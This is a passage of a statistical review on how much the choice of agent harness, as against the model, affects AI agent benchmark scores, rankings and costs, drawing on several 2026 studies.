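log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *μ* + *M*ₘ + *H*ₕ + (*MH*)ₘₕ + *T*ₜ + (*TM*)ₜₘ + (*TH*)ₜₕ.

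Using the logarithm of the odds keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. The term (*MH*)ₘₕ is the interaction. The statistical model is "mixed" because it treats some terms, such as those for named AI models, as fixed numbers to estimate, and others, such as task difficulties, as random draws from a larger population.

Starace used a smaller version, with fixed effects for model, harness and difficulty level and a random effect for each question. He fitted it with and without the interaction and tested whether including the interaction improved the fit more than chance would.

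Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat every term except *μ* as random and estimate how much each varies. They then calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks models apart from their harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = *σ*²(*M*) / [*σ*²(*M*) + *σ*²(*TM*)/*n*ₜ + *σ*²(*MH*)/*n*ₕ + *σ*²(*e*)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₕ)],

where *n*ₜ and *n*ₕ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses and *σ*²(*e*) is the remaining chance variation. More tasks reduce the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leave the interaction term as it was.

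In an invented example, the variance is 1 between models, 1 for the interaction between model and task, 0.5 for the interaction between model and harness, and 3.3 for chance. With 50 tasks in one harness, the reliability, or the share of variance in scores that comes from overall differences between models, is 0.63. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, while running the same 50 tasks in a second harness as well would raise it to 0.77. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1.

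Such a model needs enough examples of whatever it treats as random. *WorkWorlds* (2026) uses another method because its test has only eight tasks, too few to estimate how much tasks vary. Two or three harnesses are also too few to estimate how much harnesses vary in general.

### How many tasks and reruns a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, a tester first chooses the smallest difference *δ* that would matter. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks. If each agent attempts each task once and either solves it or doesn't, and *f* is the expected flip rate, the formula becomes

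*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

The constants stand for the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. The flip rates in the table come from Liu and Han's harness swaps and model swaps:

| Flip rate | Tasks to detect 5 points | Tasks to detect 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (two harnesses) | 432 | 58 |
| 26% (two models) | 809 | 113 |

The exact test needs somewhat more tasks. Liu and Han calculate that, at a flip rate of 14%, 447 tasks are enough to detect a 5.2-point difference with 80% probability, and about 65 are enough for a 13-point difference. With their 45 hard tasks, they could not detect any difference with 80% probability, and they would miss a 13-point difference about half the time. If Claude and GPT disagree on 26% of tasks, a 63-task comparison can reliably detect only a gap of at least about 17 points, more than twice Claude's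 lead in OpenHands.

Reruns help when there are no more tasks to add. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference about 36. These run counts treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they are enough to establish which agent is better on this benchmark, but not on other repairs.

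Someone with a single task needs far more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that distinguishing two of their harnesses running the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. When they compared two pairings by the average of three runs, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

A ranking of many agents needs a further correction, because each comparison is another chance for a false positive. In 20 independent comparisons of equally good agents, the probability that at least one reaches *p* < 0.05 is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent entries were not significant after correction.

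If suitable new tasks are available, adding them reduces the variance more than using the same number of runs to repeat old tasks. With *N* runs in total and *K* runs per task, the variance in Miller's formula becomes (*K* Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²])/*N*, which is smallest when every run goes to a different task. But without reruns, a tester can't tell how much of the variation comes from repeating a run, so they should run at least part of the task set twice.

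## How much the harness changes scores and rankings

Estimates of how much changing the harness changes a model's score range from about 1 percentage point to more than 50. These estimates come from different tasks, different harnesses and very different amounts of data.

Three studies report large effects from changing the harness. Before collecting any data, Starace published an analysis plan and predictions, including that at least one model would score 10 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. A defect in Anthropic's interface partly affected Starace's GAIA runs. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on office and programming work. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw, which people mostly use as personal assistants, on software repairs.

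Other studies found much smaller effects. The largest, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), used 53,100 runs on everyday errands, such as picking a restaurant from a folder of emails and saved web pages. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' own harnesses with a neutral one on programming tasks that no model could have seen in training. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on a cleaned-up set of repair tasks.

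The last column of the table is the gap in points between a model's best and worst harness, from the model with the smallest gap to the one with the largest:

| Study | Tasks | Models × harnesses | Runs per task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 139 | 5 × 3 | 3 | 3 to 28 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 | 3 × 7 | 3 | 10 to 24 |
| Yao and colleagues | 274 | 10 × 7 | 1 | 5 to 39 |
| Koc and colleagues | 100 | 12 × 5 | 9 | 4 to 18 |
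| Dan and colleagues | 642 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 to 7.5 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 2 × 3 | 1 | 2 to 8 |
| Arjmandi | 80 | 2 × 2 | 2 | 1.25 for both |

(Starace's figures are for each difficulty level separately and leave out the runs that the defect ended. Koc and colleagues couldn't run one of their 60 pairings.)

The gap between the best and worst harness tends to grow with the number of harnesses tested, because the highest and lowest scores are partly luck. Koc and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 2 points between repeats of about 300 runs. With that much variation, two equally good harnesses would differ by 2.3 points on average, and the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would differ by 5.4. The smallest gaps in Harness-Bench are about 5 points, from 274 single runs per pairing, so they may be mostly chance. Yao and colleagues give partial credit, which probably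 makes their scores vary a little less than those Koc and colleagues measured.

### When a small difference is good evidence

Studies that report small effects differ in how well they can rule out larger ones. In Arjmandi's test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. Both intervals include zero, but they also include differences large enough to decide most comparisons. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a developer's own harness gives its model a large, general advantage.

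Vats and Golev used only 50 tasks, with one run of each. Their largest gap was 8 points (interval 0 to 18), between Goose and OpenCode with the model MiniMax M2.5. These results don't prove that the choice of harness hardly matters.

The evidence from Dan and colleagues is stronger because they had 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
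| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3, the intervals for all three differences lie within 3 points of zero. Liu and Han found that reruns flipped about as many results as a change of harness did. For one DeepSeek model on 400 spreadsheet tasks, they could rule out differences above 2 points. So in some pairings the harness really does make little difference to success.

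A rerun rule in Dan and colleagues' test may have narrowed the gaps. If a run reached the 50-minute limit without a passing solution, they ran it again and counted the second attempt. They applied the rule to all nine pairings, but slow pairings hit the limit more often and so get more second attempts.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

The harness averages in ShellBench are nearly equal. Over the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, they go from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw. But gains for some models can cancel losses for others, as these six models show:

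| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0 | 54.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 54.1 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 41.9 |
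| Average of 11 models | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

Claude Code was the worst harness for all three OpenAI models and the best for five models in the lower half of the field. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi and lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

Koc and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Across all eleven models, the model accounts for 95.7%, the harness for 0.4%, and the pairing of the two, together with chance, for 4.0%. These shares depend on which models are tested, so the 0.4% doesn't show that the harness is irrelevant. The eleven models' scores range from 18.8% to 62.5%, and a wider range leaves a smaller share for everything else. Among the five best models, the relevant group for someone choosing between leading models, the model accounts for 65.6%, the harness for 16.5%, and the pairing and chance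 for about 18%.

The shares also depend on whether researchers analyse single runs or averages. Dan and colleagues attribute only 0.3% of the variation to the harness and only 2.7% to the model. They analysed the outcomes of single runs, which depend mostly on task difficulty and luck. Koc and colleagues analysed averages over 900 runs, so the two harness shares measure different things even though they are similar in size.

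In ShellBench, the harness almost never put a weak model ahead of a strong one, but it did affect which of the top models came first. GPT-6 Astra led in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 models, 44 kept the same order in all five harnesses, counting one tie as no change. Five of the 11 pairs that swapped were among the top four models, whose averages were within 4 points of each other. Another five involved Muse Wonder Full, which did unusually badly in Claude Code.

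Different kinds of task can cancel out in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8's difference of 1.25 points in Arjmandi's test is an average of two much larger ones:

| Tasks | Anthropic's harness | Neutral harness | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 changes to company software | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| 19 programming-contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |

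Shuffling the task labels produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, and there are only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. Even so, a company that mostly repairs its own software shouldn't rely on the overall figure for Opus. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern and solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

Yao and colleagues took a more practical approach to measuring how much the pairing of model and harness matters. They used some tasks to pick the best harness for each model, then checked on the remaining tasks whether this beat using one harness for all models. It raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, while average scores, which include partial credit, changed by less than 0.2. The benefit is much smaller than the gaps of 5 to 39 points in the table above, because when the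 best harness is picked after the fact, part of its lead is due to luck.

### Where the largest gaps come from

The largest effect comes from how a model's changes are submitted and has little to do with how well the harness supports the model. Zheng and colleagues connected OpenClaw, running GLM 5.1, to a set of 350 repairs in two ways. With the bare connection, the model had to write its changes as a patch with exact line numbers, and it scored 19.3%. With the full connection, it edited the files directly and the test software extracted the changes, and it scored 71.2%. Both scores are averages over three runs.

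In the bare version, the test software couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break at the end. Of the 30.9% it could apply, about 62% solved the problem (19.3% of all patches). Most of the 52-point difference therefore comes from making the model write patches by hand, which is the same kind of problem as the faulty parsers and templates described earlier.

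Once all seven harnesses had a full connection, the gap between the best and worst harness was 10.2 points for GLM 5.1, 10.2 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 24.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, which is designed to use few tokens, scored worst with every model. Excluding GenericAgent and a version of it that an AI system had tuned on the test tasks shrinks the gaps to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points, so these two harnesses account for more than half of the gap for two of the three models.

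A single mistake about which tools are available can also create a large score gap between harnesses. In Harness-Bench, nine of the ten models have gaps below 10 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode but 25.9 in Goose. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, while in Goose the model is supposed to read text files through the shell. When Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of Qwen's runs in Goose, they found 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, and 68 of these were to `read` or `read_file`. Other models switched to the shell.

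The invented calls occurred in only 33 of those tasks, so they can't explain the whole loss. In some other runs, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the plan or files the task required. In one task about recovering expired certificates, it found another way to read the files but didn't produce six of the required files.

Some of ShellBench's gaps between harnesses also come from runs that left no files. Koc and colleagues count a run as leaving no files if it failed every criterion of its task. Such runs were rare for most pairings of model and harness, but they made up 18.9% of Muse Wonder Full's runs in Claude Code and, for Gemini 4 Carbon, 13.1% in Claude Code and 13.7% in Pi. If we drop these runs, Gemini scores between 60% and 65% in every harness, so about half of its 9.6-point gap disappears. Muse Wonder Full rises from 38.1% to 47.0% in Claude Code, close to its results in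 OpenClaw and Codex. This calculation assumes the dropped runs fell on tasks of average difficulty.

Only about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6.1 Sol's runs in Claude Code left no files, so the OpenAI models' losses there need another explanation. All three OpenAI models made roughly two and a half times as many tool calls in Claude Code as they did on average. The study doesn't establish whether the extra calls caused the failures or the models made more calls because they were already struggling.

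Strict grading can turn a difference in reporting into a difference in success. In the restaurant task, the assistant had to choose a place for four people and name the files that settled the budget and the timing. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152, and in 331 runs the missing file names were the only fault. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and about outdated information from all the tasks, Codex moved from fourth place to first. The four leading harnesses had been within 0.2 points of each other, so it took little to reorder them. (OpenClaw held first place by a hundredth of a point in a study led by the OpenClaw Foundation.)

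Starace's 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions is between the plain loop and the harness with a planner, an actor and a rater. The plain loop also lacked a text editor and had a browser instead of web search. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and Opus's scores on them differed by only 1.3 points, compared with 4.3 for GPT-5.5 and 10.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the way the work is organised matters for some models, but for Opus the tools may explain most of the 28-point gap.

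Starace also switched reasoning off for every model. A harness that makes the model write a plan first may therefore add planning that the model would otherwise do by itself, so the gap could be smaller in normal use.

Context and output limits also matter. Dan and colleagues gave their models a context window of a million tokens and no cap on reasoning, which removes two known causes of large gaps. Testers should expect larger effects than GLM-5.3's 1 point on long tasks with a small context window, as in Lewis's tests, or a low output cap, as in Liu and Han's.

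### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

If strong models could cope with any harness and only weak ones needed help, as one might expect, the harness would affect scores and rankings less as models improved, and testers of the best models could stop worrying about it.

Harness-Bench provides the best evidence that stronger models' scores vary less across harnesses. Yao and colleagues compared each model's average score with the standard deviation of its scores across the seven harnesses and found a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean that every stronger model varies less than every weaker one, and 0 would mean no connection. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is −0.67, which is at the edge of statistical significance with only nine models. Five of the ten models also have averages within 0.6 points of each other, so with one run per task their order is largely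 luck.

When only fully completed tasks count, the pattern disappears, and the stronger models were no less dependent on the harness than the weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, completed 23% of tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes. Completion rates varied across harnesses by 13.5 points for both GLM models, but by only 5 for the much weaker Gemma-4-31B. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the average score and the gap in full completions is about +0.2.

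Starace had predicted that the strongest models would show the smallest gaps. Without the runs that the defect ended, the gaps between best and worst harness were these, in points:

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The three Claude models follow the prediction exactly on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest Claude model has the largest gap. In a mixed-effects analysis of all the results, the effect of the harness differed between models more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.0001), with or without the defective runs. Opus gained more from the planning harnesses than most of the other models, so Starace rejects the prediction.

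That verdict on the prediction is fair, but Opus's scores hardly differed between the two planning harnesses, which use the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, scored only 22.6% on the easier questions with the planner and executor, clearly below its result with the planner, actor and rater. With the same tools, the Claude results look more like the original prediction, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, still varied by 11 points on the harder questions.

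On ShellBench, by contrast, the stronger models' scores varied more between harnesses, with a median gap of 9.9 points for the five best models and 5.6 for the other six. The difference between models is even sharper in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office work in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's scores stayed within 1 point across four harnesses.

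Some of this disagreement comes from measuring in percentage points, because the same improvement in odds changes a score less when it is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a better harness raises the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 65%. A model that solves 50% of tasks rises to 62%, but one that solves 97% rises only to 98%. The stronger model seems to depend less on the harness, even though both models' odds improved by the same proportion.

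This probably explains much of the contrast in Dan and colleagues' results. Inkling lost 7.5 points between OpenCode and Pi and Kimi K3 lost 1.7, which looks like a large effect for the weaker model and almost none for the stronger. Counted in failures, the two are similar:

| Model | Failures in OpenCode | Failures in Pi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 8.4% | 15.9% | 1.9 |

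GLM-5.3 remains an exception, with nearly the same failure rate in all three harnesses.

Low scores also compress differences. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 8.9 points lower in Claude Code than it averaged in the other four harnesses, while the much weaker GPT-6 Luna scored only 4.6 points lower. But Luna averaged less than 20%. Claude Code lowered the odds of success by 31% for Astra, 35% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 27% for Luna, so the strong and weak models depended on the harness about equally.

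That might suggest that a model's family matters more than its strength, and Starace reaches a similar conclusion about the benefit of planning harnesses. But the family pattern didn't carry over to Harness-Bench, where the three GPT-5.6 models had their best or second-best average scores in Claude Code. The model releases, the version of Claude Code, the tasks and the scoring all differed between the two studies, and nobody has tested which of these differences caused the reversal.

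The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that stronger models depend less on the harness. Weak models seem more likely to break down completely, as Qwen did in Goose. But ordinary losses of 5 to 10 points occur at every level of ability, so a tester needs the second harness even for strong models.

### Where cost changes more than success

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in score. A ShellBench run cost an average of $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw, although the two harnesses had the same average score. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, but scored 2.9 points higher in Pi. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost nearly eight times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, and scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code.

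A harness that costs more to run doesn't reliably score higher. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost three times as much as OpenClaw in Harness-Bench and fully completed fewer tasks (24.8% against 31.0%). It made an average of 38 requests per task, while no other harness averaged more than about 15. In Zheng and colleagues' test of 350 repairs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent scored 71.5% for $12, Hermes 81.7% for $36, and ZeroClaw 76.1% for $99. Whether Hermes's extra 10 points over GenericAgent are worth three times the price depends on what a repair is worth to the user.

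The harness's effect on token use also depends on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness that Dan and colleagues tried.

Vats and Golev's most striking figure, that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, is less reliable. They took Goose's own total, but for OpenCode they added up the input, the output and the tokens that the provider had cached from earlier queries. Their figure for a Goose run with Qwen 3.6 Plus, about 13,500 tokens over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, is implausibly low because every query normally repeats the instructions, tool definitions and history. Goose's total probably leaves most of this out. In Harness-Bench, where Yao and colleagues counted tokens the same way for every harness, OpenCode used only about a third more than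 Goose, and Goose was slightly more expensive.

Arjmandi made a similar mistake, counting the neutral harness's cached tokens twice, and corrected it. Some software includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, and some lists them separately. Arjmandi's program added them to a count that already included them. The first version of the paper put the neutral harness's cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of Anthropic's harness for Opus 4.8, and at 1.8 times that of OpenAI's for GPT-5.5. The corrected figures are 1.3 to 1.6 times for Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times for GPT-5.5.

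Even the corrected figure for Opus is uncertain, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without recording their usage. The ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness incurred the unrecorded cost, so the neutral harness may even have been cheaper. Arjmandi discovered the gap by comparing the calculated cost with the money that left each account. The two agreed to within 4% for OpenAI, but more than a quarter of the Anthropic spending was missing from the records.
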